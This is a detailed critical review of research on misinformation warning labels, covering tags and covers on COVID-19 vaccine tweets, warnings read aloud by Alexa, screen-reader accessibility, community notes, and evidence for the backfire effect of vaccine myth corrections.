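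A cover did better than no label, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did better than a tag. The researchers conclude that covers work and tags do not, but they compared each label only with no label. For the tag, U was 1620.5, or 58% of pairs, presumably also in favour of the unlabelled tweet. With groups this small, the uncertainty around 58% runs from about 47% to 69%, which includes the cover's 66%. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about p = .17 for the difference between tag and cover.

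Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret because, unlike the tag, the cover came before the tweet, used more words and called the content misleading. If the cover's advantage came from its wording, Twitter could have had the same benefit from a blunter tag. There is also some evidence against warning people in advance. In a 2021 experiment by Nadia Brashier and colleagues, people who read headlines and then learned whether they were true judged them more accurately a week later than people who learned this beforehand.

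The results for the true tweet that narrowly missed statistical significance deserve more attention than the researchers give them. They take these results as a sign that participants judged the content for themselves and ignored the false warnings. Yet the U values for the two labels imply that if each rating given with a label were paired with each rating given without one, the same group would have the higher rating in about 60% of pairs. That is a slightly bigger gap than for the tag on the misleading tweet. The paper doesn't say which group gave the higher ratings. If the labels lowered the ratings, a larger study might well have found that wrongly placed warnings do harm on screen too.

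Some people may also have rated whether the quotation was accurate, not whether the claim was true. Someone who had seen the New York Times article could rate the misleading tweet "very accurate" because the doctors did say it, and still think the vaccine was safe.

### Who believed which tweet

Participants also rated how much they agreed that COVID-19 vaccines were unsafe and that natural herd immunity made vaccination unnecessary. Here are the correlations between those ratings and the accuracy ratings. A low score seems to mean agreement, as in the study of reworded answers, so a negative correlation would mean that people who agreed more with the statement tended to rate the tweet as more accurate.

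| Tweet and label | Vaccines are unsafe | Herd immunity makes them unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading, no label | −.329 | −.387 |
| Misleading, tag | −.612 | −.529 |
| Misleading, cover | Not significant | Not significant |
| True, no label | Not significant | −.445 |
| True, tag | −.344 | Not significant |
| True, cover | −.473 | Not significant |

People who thought vaccines unsafe were more inclined to believe the misleading tweet, with or without a tag, as one would expect since it said that a vaccine might have killed someone. With a cover, the correlation was not significant. For 53 people, that puts it below about −.27 in strength, and the difference from the −.329 for the unlabeled tweet could easily be due to chance. The correlation with a cover is probably weaker than the −.612 with a tag (p of about .03 at most), so there is some evidence that ratings depended less on prior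 belief with a cover than with a tag.

People who considered the vaccines safe tended to doubt the true tweet, which gave the CDC's guidance, when it had a warning tag or cover. Sharevski and colleagues point out that the guidance, although correct, was bad news about vaccines because it reminded people that some of them could have a serious reaction. Vaccine supporters therefore had both the bad news and a false warning as reasons to reject the tweet.

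However, the labels may have contributed little to this doubt. On the herd immunity question, supporters doubted the true tweet only when it had no label. The same happened when the researchers grouped people by their own vaccination plans. Hesitant people typically rated the unlabelled CDC guidance "somewhat accurate", while people who wanted the vaccine typically rated it "not very accurate". The label's apparent effect therefore depends on which question the researchers used to identify supporters.

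Ratings of the misleading tweet's accuracy differed significantly by vaccination plans with a tag and with a cover. In both cases, hesitant people typically said "somewhat accurate" and willing people "not very accurate". Undecided people typically said "not at all accurate", but the whole study included only 21 of them, or three or four per group. When the question was whether children should be vaccinated, the same difference between hesitant and willing people appeared with a tag but was not significant with a cover.

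Among people who saw the unlabelled CDC guidance, those who thought an effective vaccine was possible found the guidance more accurate than those who did not. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people who wanted the vaccine found the guidance less accurate. Only 33 participants doubted that an effective vaccine was possible, so this comparison includes only about six doubters. The printed p-value of .005 also looks wrong, because the chi-square beside it, 3.969, gives about .046 when there are only two answers to compare.

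The researchers tested whether each of five beliefs or plans was linked to the ratings in each of six groups, and 15 of the 30 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce one or two, so prior views were clearly related to ratings. The pattern of which combinations were significant is much less reliable. Each group had around 53 people, a dozen of them hesitant, so a link can easily be significant under a tag but not under a cover even when the two labels have the same effect.

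### The tweets in Alexa's voice

Gover and Sharevski built an Alexa skill called Twitter Reader and recorded someone using it. When a tweet had a tag, Alexa read the tweet and then said, "Get the facts about COVID nineteen". When a tweet had a cover, Alexa first read the warning, including the part about the public interest, and asked whether the user wanted to hear the tweet. Participants could replay the recording and change their rating.

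Neither spoken warning detectably changed ratings of the misleading tweet, which listeners typically found "somewhat accurate" in all three versions. The cover did lower ratings of the true tweet, from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate". The reported difference between the averages was 0.619 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard no warning would rate the true tweet higher than one who heard the cover about 67% of the time. The spoken cover lowered ratings of the true tweet about as much as the on-screen cover had lowered ratings of a misleading one.

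The researchers worry that someone could exploit this by publishing a skill that inserts false warnings. This is their best-supported conclusion, because random assignment means the warning very probably caused the drop. The listeners reacted reasonably, and the fault lay with whoever attached the warning. Most people cannot check CDC guidance from memory, so they have good reason to trust a tweet less when they hear that it broke the rules on misleading information.

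The same cover had no effect on the misleading tweet, which is harder to explain. Gover and Sharevski suggest that listeners saw the tweet as an unconfirmed rumour, because at the time no official body had rejected a link between the vaccine and the Florida death. But participants in the screen experiment knew no more, and the cover worked on them. The misleading tweet also named a newspaper and described a particular death, which may have made it sound credible, whereas the CDC guidance came from an account called TheVirusMonitor, which nobody could have heard of.

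Accuracy ratings differed with listeners' vaccination plans only when Alexa read a warning cover. After the warning, hesitant listeners typically rated the misleading tweet "somewhat accurate", while willing and undecided listeners rated it inaccurate (p = .007). The groups split the same way on the true tweet (p = .040). Both tweets contained bad news about vaccines, so hesitant and willing listeners again seem to have judged them by whether they suited their existing views.

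The researchers also say that political independents trusted Alexa less than Republicans and Democrats did, and so judged the true tweet better. They do not report asking participants how much they trusted Alexa. Independents did rate that tweet higher after a cover, but the difference was barely significant (p = .046). The groups were also small, since about 50 people would have included around 13 independents and eight or nine Republicans.

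### Why a spoken warning might work differently

Participants were not randomly assigned to read or listen. The two experiments recruited different people, and everyone in the second owned or used an Alexa device. A rough comparison of the two results for the cover on the misleading tweet gives a p-value of about .05, so it is uncertain whether its effect differed between screen and sound, though there are good reasons to expect a difference.

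On a screen, Twitter's blue type and a symbol set the tag apart from the tweet. Alexa reads both in the same voice, so a listener who hears a tweet about a blood disorder followed by "Get the facts about COVID nineteen" could reasonably think the tag was the end of the tweet and that its author was recommending further reading. The listener also doesn't get the link. Gover and Sharevski suggest that Alexa could change its tone or volume for warnings, or say plainly that the tweet seems to be spreading misinformation and offer to check the CDC's website.

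The cover may also lose some of its effect when read aloud. Alexa asked whether to read the tweet, but the person in the recording answered, so participants never had to decide for themselves. The warning also takes about 15 seconds to say, and its second sentence, about the public interest, partly weakens the first. A reader can see both sentences together, whereas a listener hears the reassuring one last.

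In *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, a position paper on fact-checking audio, Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) collect evidence that pitch, pace and emotion affect how credible a speaker sounds, even when the words are identical. They also note that a visual label stays on a post, while a podcast keeps playing as the listener takes it in. They mainly discuss human speakers. Alexa's even delivery may make a rumour sound less urgent than it would from an angry podcast host, but it also makes a rumour and an official statement sound alike.

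People who are blind or have low vision have had this problem for years, because many of them use a screen reader, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud. *Accessibility for Trust and Safety Flows*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a test of several apps with screen readers. On Android phones, the screen reader skipped Twitter's labels on election misinformation. In some apps, a screen reader may still read a post aloud when a cover hides it from sighted users.

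When software does read a label, it usually reads it last, because most platforms place labels below the post. The Stanford researchers suspected that this makes labels less effective, because the listener has already heard the whole claim. They recommended putting the label first in the reading order, even if it stays at the bottom of the screen. This describes Alexa's tag exactly. The researchers did not test the idea, and Brashier's result is a reason to test it before assuming that earlier labels work better.

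Sharevski and Zeidieh (2023), in *Designing and Conducting Usability Research on Social Media Misinformation*, interviewed 29 blind or low-vision social media users and had them go through labelled posts on their own devices. 62% of the participants did not notice the labels or ignored them when the software read them out, and only 28% used them to judge a post. Some asked for a sound or vibration before the content, and some wanted the platforms to remove labels.

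Some of this inattention probably comes from how people use screen readers. Lau and Peterson (2023), in *A Research Framework and Initial Study of Browser Security*, describe earlier research in which blind users skimmed pages by ear, playing speech at high speed and jumping between headings and links. They can easily miss a warning that isn't a heading or that comes after the part they wanted. An Alexa user can't skim this way, so the 62% may overstate how many people would miss a tag on a smart speaker.

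One participant in *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated media, described hearing the video and the screen reader at the same time and not knowing which to follow. In *I Don’t Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth* (Sharevski and Zeidieh, 2025), 13 blind or low-vision TikTok users found the platform's warnings inaccessible in 93% of cases. They proposed "audio frictions", sounds that would interrupt the content and explain what might be wrong with it.

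*Everything We Hear* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina, 2024) suggests a similar warning for all podcast listeners, a short sound that marks a false claim, because a spoken interruption would break the listener's train of thought. The sound could play before the claim, after it, at both ends or underneath it. The researchers planned to test alarm bells against sounds related to the topic, such as buzzing for an episode about carpenter bees, and to check whether listeners understood without training that the sound meant misinformation. The paper describes the experiment but reports no results. One open question is whether prior beliefs affect how people respond to the sound, which would matter even more for vaccines than for a topic like carpenter bees.

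These interviews and proposals are about whether people notice and understand a spoken warning. An experiment on belief would need to play the same warning in different positions and voices, and include an on-screen version.

### Did the warnings make anyone believe more?

Sharevski and colleagues suggest that their warning labels may have backfired, making the misleading tweet seem more accurate to vaccine sceptics. Their main argument is that hesitant people rated the tweet "somewhat accurate" when it had a tag or a cover, while hesitant and willing people's ratings did not differ significantly when the tweet had no label.

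Their own correlations weaken this argument. People who thought vaccines unsafe also found the unlabelled tweet more accurate, at r = −.329. The correlation was stronger under a tag, at −.612, and the question is whether this increase could be due to chance. Fisher's z-transformation puts correlations on a scale where their random error depends only on the number of people. On that scale −.612 becomes −0.712 and −.329 becomes −0.342. If each group had 53 people, then, ignoring the signs,

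z = (0.712 − 0.342) / √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.370 / 0.2 = 1.85

which gives a p-value of about .06. This is suggestive at best, particularly as it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made.

Even a stronger correlation would not show that the label backfired. Suppose that, without a label, people who think vaccines are unsafe give the tweet an average accuracy rating of 3.0 and vaccine supporters give it 2.5. With a label, sceptics still give it 3.0 but supporters give it 2.3. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.7 and the correlation is stronger, but only because the label lowered supporters' ratings. For a backfire, the sceptics' average would have to rise, say to 3.3.

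The published ratings don't suggest that the warning label changed how accurate people thought the tweet was. Vaccine-hesitant people who saw the label typically rated the tweet "somewhat accurate", which was also the typical rating among everyone who saw it without a label. With or without the label, Republicans and independents typically rated the tweet "somewhat accurate" and Democrats "not very accurate".

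The researchers acknowledge that they assessed everyone only once, so they can't say whether any particular sceptic became more convinced. They also did not publish a comparison between hesitant people who saw the tweet with a label and those who saw it without one, which would be the closest substitute. The 70 hesitant participants were spread over six groups, so that comparison would have about 12 people on each side. It could reliably detect only a difference of more than a full standard deviation, or roughly one step on the four-point scale.

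The Alexa experiment offers a better case for backfire. The cover made no difference on average to the misleading tweet, yet hesitant and willing listeners disagreed about it significantly only when they heard the cover. Perhaps willing listeners lowered their ratings, hesitant listeners raised theirs and the two changes cancelled out. If 11 people in a group of 51 were hesitant, as in the screen experiment, and the other 40 lowered their ratings by a quarter of a step, the hesitant ones would have had to go up by

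(40 × 0.25) / 11 = 0.9

or almost a full step. Hesitant listeners typically rated the tweet "somewhat accurate" after the warning, so before it they would have had to find the tweet "not very accurate", although it said what they already feared. A chance difference between groups is more likely.

The researchers also treat the results as "belief echoes", in their looser sense. Even that sense may be too strong for the tag, because "Get the facts about COVID-19" doesn't require anyone to give up a belief. A sceptic could agree with it and click on the link hoping to read more about blood disorders.

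### Labels that say a claim is false

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) found that tagging social media headlines "Rated false" reduced belief in them more than tagging them "Disputed". Both tags had a modest effect, which generally held whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics. A general warning about misleading articles also reduced belief in false headlines, but it made people trust true ones less.

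Both vaccine-label papers cite this experiment in their introductions as evidence that labels make people believe misinformation more. The experiment found the opposite, and both papers describe it correctly a few pages later.

The wording of Twitter's "disputed" tags may partly explain their disappointing results. "Disputed" means only that someone disagrees with a claim, which the claim's supporters already know. Lees, McCarter and Sarno, in *Twitter’s Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, tested the tag that Twitter used during the 2020 US election on 318 people and found that it did not reduce belief among Democrats, Republicans or independents. PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* summarises another election study, in which some Trump supporters were more likely to believe false claims that carried the tag.

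A label also has to be noticed to work. The experiment in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* found no effect from Twitter-style tags identifying accounts as state-affiliated, apparently because people rarely noticed them. Fact-check labels in the same experiment did lower belief.

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applies a lesson from web browsers to disinformation warnings. Early browser warnings appeared in a toolbar and people ignored them, so browsers now show a full-page warning before opening a dangerous site. In one security study, 79% of people heeded warnings that blocked the page, compared with 13% for warnings that did not.

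The researchers asked 40 people to look up facts on Google and attached a disinformation warning to one of the websites they could use. Half the participants saw a line of text beside the search result. The others saw a full-page warning after clicking on the result. Most people in the first group failed to notice or understand the warning, while those in the second often switched to another site.

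A second study, with 238 people and eight designs of full-page warning, makes this less encouraging. Some designs informed or frightened people more than others, but neither understanding the warning nor fearing harm explained who switched. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that people may have found the warning a nuisance and taken an easier route. That might be enough for a platform that wants fewer people to read a vaccine rumour, but it would do little for a parent who clicks through, and it may not carry over to a recording in which someone else tells Alexa to go ahead. The study measured where people looked for information, so it can't explain why the cover on the vaccine tweet lowered accuracy ratings.

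Data from Twitter are harder to interpret. Zannettou collected 18,765 tweets from 2020 that carried a warning or quoted a tweet with one, nearly all from November and December. Tweets with warnings got more likes, retweets and replies than other tweets. The warnings may not have caused this, because Twitter gave priority to labelling tweets that were already popular, and Zannettou had no record of when each label appeared. Many of the replies and quotes also mocked or debunked the tweet. Sharevski and colleagues report that Twitter's own figures showed a 29% fall in quote tweets of labelled posts.

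Sharevski and colleagues' evidence that warning labels backfire includes Zannettou's finding that Republicans posted 72% of the labelled tweets. But that figure shows who posted the claims Twitter chose to label, which were mostly about election fraud, and doesn't measure whether a label made any reader more convinced. Only 26 of the 2,244 tweets with a warning directly attached carried the label "Get the facts about COVID-19". Some tweets seem to have received the COVID-19 label only because they contained the words "oxygen" and "frequency". Anyone who saw the label on such a tweet had a reason to ignore it the next time.

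The best evidence on how warnings affect people who distrust their source comes from Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. They combined data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false news posts, and about half, chosen at random, saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

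These are relative reductions. If 40 in 100 people would believe a headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one, or about 35 among those who most distrust fact-checkers. Distrust more than halved the label's effect on belief but did not remove or reverse it. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons why labels still work on distrustful people. Some may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show which side they are on. Others may think fact-checkers are competent but choose their targets unfairly, in which case a warning about a particular headline would still be informative. A warning may also prompt people to look at the headline again.

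The headlines in those experiments were largely political, and many people had probably never seen them. A mother who has avoided vaccines for years has more invested in a claim about vaccine deaths than most readers have in a story about a senator. The results make it less likely that sceptics in the vaccine experiments reacted against the labels because they distrusted Twitter, but they don't show how large the effect would be for vaccines. The vaccine studies were also too small to rule out an effect like the one Martel and Rand found. With 53 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, and will usually miss a difference half that size.

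Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carry warnings, people become more inclined to believe the false headlines without them, but Clayton and colleagues found no such effect for their tags. This side effect, if it occurs, would matter a great deal on a platform that labels only a small share of false posts. Most experiments put warnings only on false content, as Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) point out, although real systems sometimes label accurate posts. The two vaccine experiments also tested warnings on accurate content, and the harm to the true tweet in the Alexa study shows why others should.

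Making a label more explicit can also put people off. In *Meaningful Context, a Red Flag, or Both?* (2022), participants judged redesigned Twitter warnings, including a red flag placed over the tweet. Several objected that the longer texts sounded like Twitter's opinion, and some reacted badly to the red.

### Community notes in place of labels

Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, so the tag and cover from these experiments no longer appear on new vaccine posts. X now relies mainly on Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, while the vaccine experiments were under way.

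On X, volunteers propose short notes explaining what is wrong with a post, usually with a link, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. This rule keeps one political side from controlling the notes, but a note on a divisive subject may appear after most people have seen the post, or not at all.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. It ended the American fact-checking programme that April but kept the programme running elsewhere at the time. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post changed their minds when they saw a fact-checker's warning. Some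 of them would probably have changed their minds anyway, but the figure has no comparison group to show how many.

A community note is closer to a correction than the label "Get the facts about COVID-19" was, because it addresses the particular claim. Twitter's volunteers could, for example, have written under the misleading tweet that researchers had linked the blood disorder to the virus and had not established that the vaccine caused it. A sceptic might still reject that, but would at least know what the volunteers were disputing.

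The notes on vaccines seem to be mostly accurate. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues examined a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X and reported in 2024 that about 97% were entirely accurate. Around half cited highly credible sources, such as research papers. The study covered only notes that X had shown to the public, so it did not measure how many false vaccine posts went without a note. It also did not test whether reading the notes changed anyone's beliefs.

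The closest evidence on belief comes from a study of political content. Sharevski, Distler and Alt (2025), in *Helps me Take the Post With a Grain of Salt*, showed manipulated political content to 925 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and to 649 more afterward. A warning cover made the content seem less accurate to participants, as did a label combined with a community note. The study does not list the plain label among the effective warnings. Participants trusted the notes more than the labels and covers, especially notes that relied on outside fact-checkers.

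The notes came with a label, so the study can't show what a note would do alone. None of the warnings changed people's willingness to share the content, mostly because they already worried that sharing something fake would make them look bad. Vaccine posts may be different, because a parent who passes on a warning about a blood disorder may think she is protecting her friends, and worry more about staying silent than about being wrong.

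Notes would also be awkward to read aloud. *Hey Alexa, What do You Know About the COVID-19 Vaccine?* reported in 2021 that voice assistants put no warnings on what they said, and a skill that reads out posts from X today would need a way to handle the notes. A note is longer than a tag, usually refers to a link and sits below the post. If Alexa read it in the same voice immediately after the post, a listener might not realise that the post had ended and that the rest was written by volunteers.

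## The backfire effect and how far it holds for vaccines

The claim that warning labels made vaccine sceptics more likely to believe a misleading tweet had little support, but the worry that correcting a myth can strengthen it was already well known by 2021.

### What counts as a backfire

In the strict sense, a correction backfires when people believe a false claim more strongly after the correction than before it, or more strongly than similar people who never saw the correction. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews the research using this definition, which excludes several findings that other papers cite as backfire. For example, some studies found that people later misremembered more myths as true than facts as false. Without a comparison with people who saw no correction, this doesn't show that the correction did harm.

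The definition covers beliefs but not plans. If a mother accepts a correction about autism but then feels less willing to have her son vaccinated, the correction has not strictly backfired, though her nurse could reasonably call it a failure. Some researchers use "backfire" for almost any unwanted result. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, a test of short videos about manipulative techniques, even uses it for a drop in viewers' confidence that they could spot manipulation.

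One proposed cause of backfire is that a correction threatens a person's worldview, which might set off motivated reasoning so strong that they end up believing the claim more than before. If so, backfire should appear immediately, and mainly among people with a strong stake in the claim.

Familiarity is another possible cause of backfire. The sentence "MMR does not cause autism" pairs MMR with autism again, and people tend to mistake familiar statements for true ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it is well established for claims that nobody corrects. A father who reads the correction might forget the "not" within a week and recognise only the claim. Backfire of this kind could happen to anyone, but it should take time to appear and be strongest for myths the reader had never heard before.

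The third is fear. Parents who see photographs of children with measles may become anxious and attach that anxiety to the vaccine. The photographs don't correct any false claim about vaccines, so a resulting rise in false belief would not strictly be a backfire. Research on vaccine backfire usually includes such messages anyway.

### The political experiments

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the effect famous with a 2010 paper. In five experiments, students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles that contained a politician's dubious claim and, in some versions, a correction. In 2005, a correction about weapons of mass destruction made conservatives more convinced that such weapons had been found in Iraq. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) point out in *Processing political misinformation* that a year later the correction moved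 conservatives towards the truth. Only conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem still became more convinced of the claim.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, stresses that only two of the five experiments in the earlier paper produced a backfire effect, and that many people wrongly took that paper to mean that all corrections do harm.

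Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who also worked on the ten-country study of vaccine fact-checks, looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 politically charged issues with more than 10,000 people. None of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. If corrections had no effect, chance alone should have produced about four apparent backfires across 52 issues and three groups (52 × 3 × 0.025 = 3.9).

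This is strong evidence about American politics. But a parent deciding about her own baby might react differently, so the vaccine studies need a closer look.

### Less belief in the myth, less willingness to vaccinate

Swire-Thompson's review lists a 2014 trial of messages about MMR among the reported backfire effects, but the trial's correction made parents' beliefs more accurate. For the trial, published as *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues surveyed 1,759 American parents twice in the summer of 2011. In the first survey, parents answered eight questions about their attitudes to vaccines. In the second, about twelve days later, each parent read one of four messages or, in the control group, a text about feeding birds.

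The autism correction explained that scientific studies had found no evidence of a link between MMR and autism. A second message described the symptoms and dangers of measles, mumps and rubella. A third told the story of a baby who went to hospital with measles, and a fourth showed photographs of children with the three diseases. Most of the text came almost word for word from the CDC, though the researchers didn't tell parents this.

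Parents then rated how strongly they agreed that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children, how likely MMR was to cause serious side effects, and how likely they would be to give MMR to a future child. The table compares each message with the bird text. An odds ratio below 1 means parents who got the message tended to give lower ratings than those who got the bird text, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

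| Message | Vaccines cause autism | MMR has serious side effects | Would give MMR to next child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism correction | 0.55* | 0.81 | 0.52* |
| Disease risks | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Story of a sick baby | 1.35 | 1.92* | 1.09 |
| Photographs of sick children | 1.47* | 1.18 | 1.29 |

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, 8.9% of those in the control group would strongly agree that vaccines cause autism, according to the researchers' model. Their odds are 0.089 / 0.911, or 0.098. The correction multiplies this by 0.55, giving 0.054, and

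0.054 / (1 + 0.054) = 0.051

so about 5.1% would strongly agree after reading it. The correction's effect on this belief did not differ detectably between parents with more and less favourable attitudes.

Yet the same correction lowered intention to vaccinate among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines. The predicted share of this group who were "very likely" to give a future child MMR was 70% in the control group and 45% among those who read the correction. The correction had no significant effect on the other parents' intention.

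Nyhan and colleagues had predicted that the correction would make the parents least favourable to vaccines believe the myth more and want the vaccine less. Only the prediction about intention came true. They call the result "a potentially dangerous backfire effect", but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because belief in the corrected claim went down.

If it is real, this would still be a serious side effect of a correction, and chance is unlikely to explain it within this trial. The odds ratio for these parents was 0.36, with a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.64, which corresponds to a p-value of about .0006. That would remain significant after adjusting for all twelve comparisons of intention (four messages in each of three attitude groups).

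The researchers suggest that parents defended their attitude by thinking of other worries. A mother who could no longer object to MMR because of autism might start to worry that it combines three vaccines in one injection. That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask parents what they were thinking, and she may also have wondered why anyone needed to tell her that a vaccine was safe.

The "least favourable" parents were lukewarm about vaccines, and few can have been firm opponents. Their attitudes averaged 3.0, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5, and most of those who read about birds said they were "very likely" to choose MMR, the top answer on a six-point scale. The parents behind the 25-point drop in that answer would not necessarily all refuse the vaccine, since many may have moved down only one step.

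### A similar result for flu, and a failed replication

In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, Nyhan and Reifler found much the same pattern with another vaccine. In October 2012 they asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about serious side effects from vaccines, and classed the 24% who were very or extremely concerned as highly concerned. They then randomly assigned each person to read that the flu vaccine cannot give people flu, read about the dangers of flu, or read nothing.

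Across the whole sample, 43% said it was somewhat or very accurate that the flu vaccine can give you the flu. The correction reduced that share from 70% to 51% among the highly concerned, and from 39% to 27% among everyone else. But the share of highly concerned people who said they were likely to get a flu vaccine fell from 46% to 27%. The correction did not significantly change intention among the rest, and the message about the dangers of flu had no significant effect on either group.

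Again, people believed the myth less and wanted the vaccine less. The highly concerned group had about 240 people, or 80 per message, so the 19-point fall in intention has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The correction also failed to convince this group that the vaccine was safe in general. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that belief in specific myths may reflect a broader dislike of vaccines, in which case correcting the myths one at a time would achieve little. This could explain why intention did not rise, but not why it fell.

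Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the flu experiment as part of a larger study and did not find the effect. Haglin describes the original as showing that corrections increase false beliefs, although belief in the flu myth fell in that study. One failed replication doesn't prove that the first result was a fluke, but only the original survey has found that the correction reduced intention to get a flu vaccine.

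Neither study by Nyhan and Reifler could detect a backfire that takes days to develop. In the MMR trial, parents answered the questions immediately after reading the message. The flu researchers questioned participants again in November, but so many of the highly concerned ones had dropped out that the answers could not support a conclusion.

### Myths and facts on the same page

The fear that repeating a myth strengthens it comes largely from an unpublished experiment with a leaflet about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading its list of myths and facts, people remembered some myths as facts and viewed flu vaccination less favourably than people who never saw it. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues later advised communicators to avoid mentioning the myth at all. On this advice, as he recalled on Shaping Tomorrow's World, a doctor would say that vaccinations save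 many lives rather than call it a myth that they cause autism.

That may be good advice for a poster, but it would be hard to follow in a conversation, because a parent who asks whether MMR causes autism needs an answer that mentions autism.

Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, produced some of the best evidence that correcting vaccine myths can backfire. They randomly assigned 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples to four groups of 30. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths, including one about MMR and autism, beside ten facts. Another saw charts comparing the risks of measles, mumps and rubella with those of the MMR vaccine. A third saw photographs of unvaccinated children with those diseases, and the control group read tips on avoiding medical errors. Everyone answered three questions immediately afterwards and again a week later.

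Just after reading, the myth-and-fact group scored about 0.3 points below the control group on the autism question, which had a five-point scale. Over the next week its average rose by 1.13 points while the control group's stayed the same, so it ended up 0.8 points higher than the control group:

−0.33 + 1.13 = 0.80

This fits the strict definition of a backfire effect, since people who saw the correction believed the myth more than people who did not. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = .002). The group that saw the correction was also more hesitant than the control group about giving a future child MMR. The timing is consistent with the familiarity explanation, in which memory of the correction fades while the myth still feels familiar.

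A second study, Pluviano, Watt and colleagues (2019), in *Parents’ beliefs in misinformation about vaccines are strengthened by pro-vaccine campaigns*, tested the booklet on 60 Italian parents. Belief that vaccines cause autism rose from 2.27 to 2.63 over a week among parents who read the booklet, and fell from 2.37 to 2.17 among those who did not. The difference between these changes is

(2.63 − 2.27) − (2.17 − 2.37) = 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56

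More than a third of the difference between the two groups comes from the control group, whose belief fell for no obvious reason after they read about medical errors. Belief in serious side effects followed the same pattern, but plans to vaccinate barely changed in either group.

The two groups of parents also differed in age, which is a reason for caution. Those who read the booklet were 32.2 years old on average, and those in the control group were 38.1. With 30 people in each group, random assignment would produce an age gap that large less than once in ten thousand tries. Something may have gone wrong with the assignment, and if so, the groups may have differed in other ways too.

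### The replication with a better measure

In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the 2017 experiment with 380 adults in the UK, using the original materials and the same one-week delay. They added a fifth group, which read the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, without any facts. If repeating myths does harm, the harm should have been greatest in this group, because it had almost nothing else to remember.

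Ecker and colleagues changed the measurements in two ways. Participants answered three of the questions before reading anything and again afterwards. The Edinburgh team had also surveyed participants beforehand, but had not used that survey in the 2017 analysis. The second change was to measure concern about side effects, belief in the autism link and vaccine hesitancy with seven questions each instead of one.

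People who read the myths and facts were less concerned about side effects than the control group immediately afterwards (p < .001), and less inclined to believe in the autism link (p = .009). After a week, these differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .017 and .026). No group, including the people who saw only myths, had significantly stronger false beliefs than the control group at either time. None of the messages changed vaccine hesitancy.

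Ecker and colleagues looked for a worldview backfire by measuring people's general attitudes to vaccines with twelve questions. They also asked how far people agreed that "My views about vaccinations are central to my identity" and that vaccinations were an important topic to them. They then multiplied the attitude score by the identity score, so someone who distrusted vaccines and saw this as part of who they were would score higher than someone who distrusted them but didn't think about them much.

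This comes closer to measuring personal conviction than anything in the Alexa or Twitter studies. However, it leaves out certainty and morals, and a vaccine supporter might also call the topic important. In the highest-scoring third, the myths and facts again reduced concern about side effects at first, and no message backfired.

Ecker and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differ from the Edinburgh team's. Vaccine scepticism may have been greater in 2016, particularly in Italy, which made childhood vaccines compulsory the following year. In that case, the original backfire may have come from students defending a worldview rather than from familiarity. The original result may also have been a false positive from a small sample with single-question measures. The single questions can't be the whole explanation, because Ecker and colleagues found no backfire when they analysed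 those same questions separately.

Other tests of repetition had similar results. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled ten studies and found that repeating the myth in a correction made no significant difference to how much people changed their beliefs. In *COVID-19 myth-busting*, Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022) had 2,215 people in the UK rate eleven myths before and after seeing corrections that stated the myth, gave only facts, or used a question and answer. All three formats reduced agreement with the myths immediately, and the reduction was still there at least six days later among the 1,291 people in the final analysis.

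Challenger and colleagues did not include a group that saw no corrections, so some of the improvement may have happened without them. In Ecker's experiment, even people who read about medical errors became less concerned about vaccines. Only two of the eleven myths that Challenger and colleagues tested were about vaccines, and neither was about safety.

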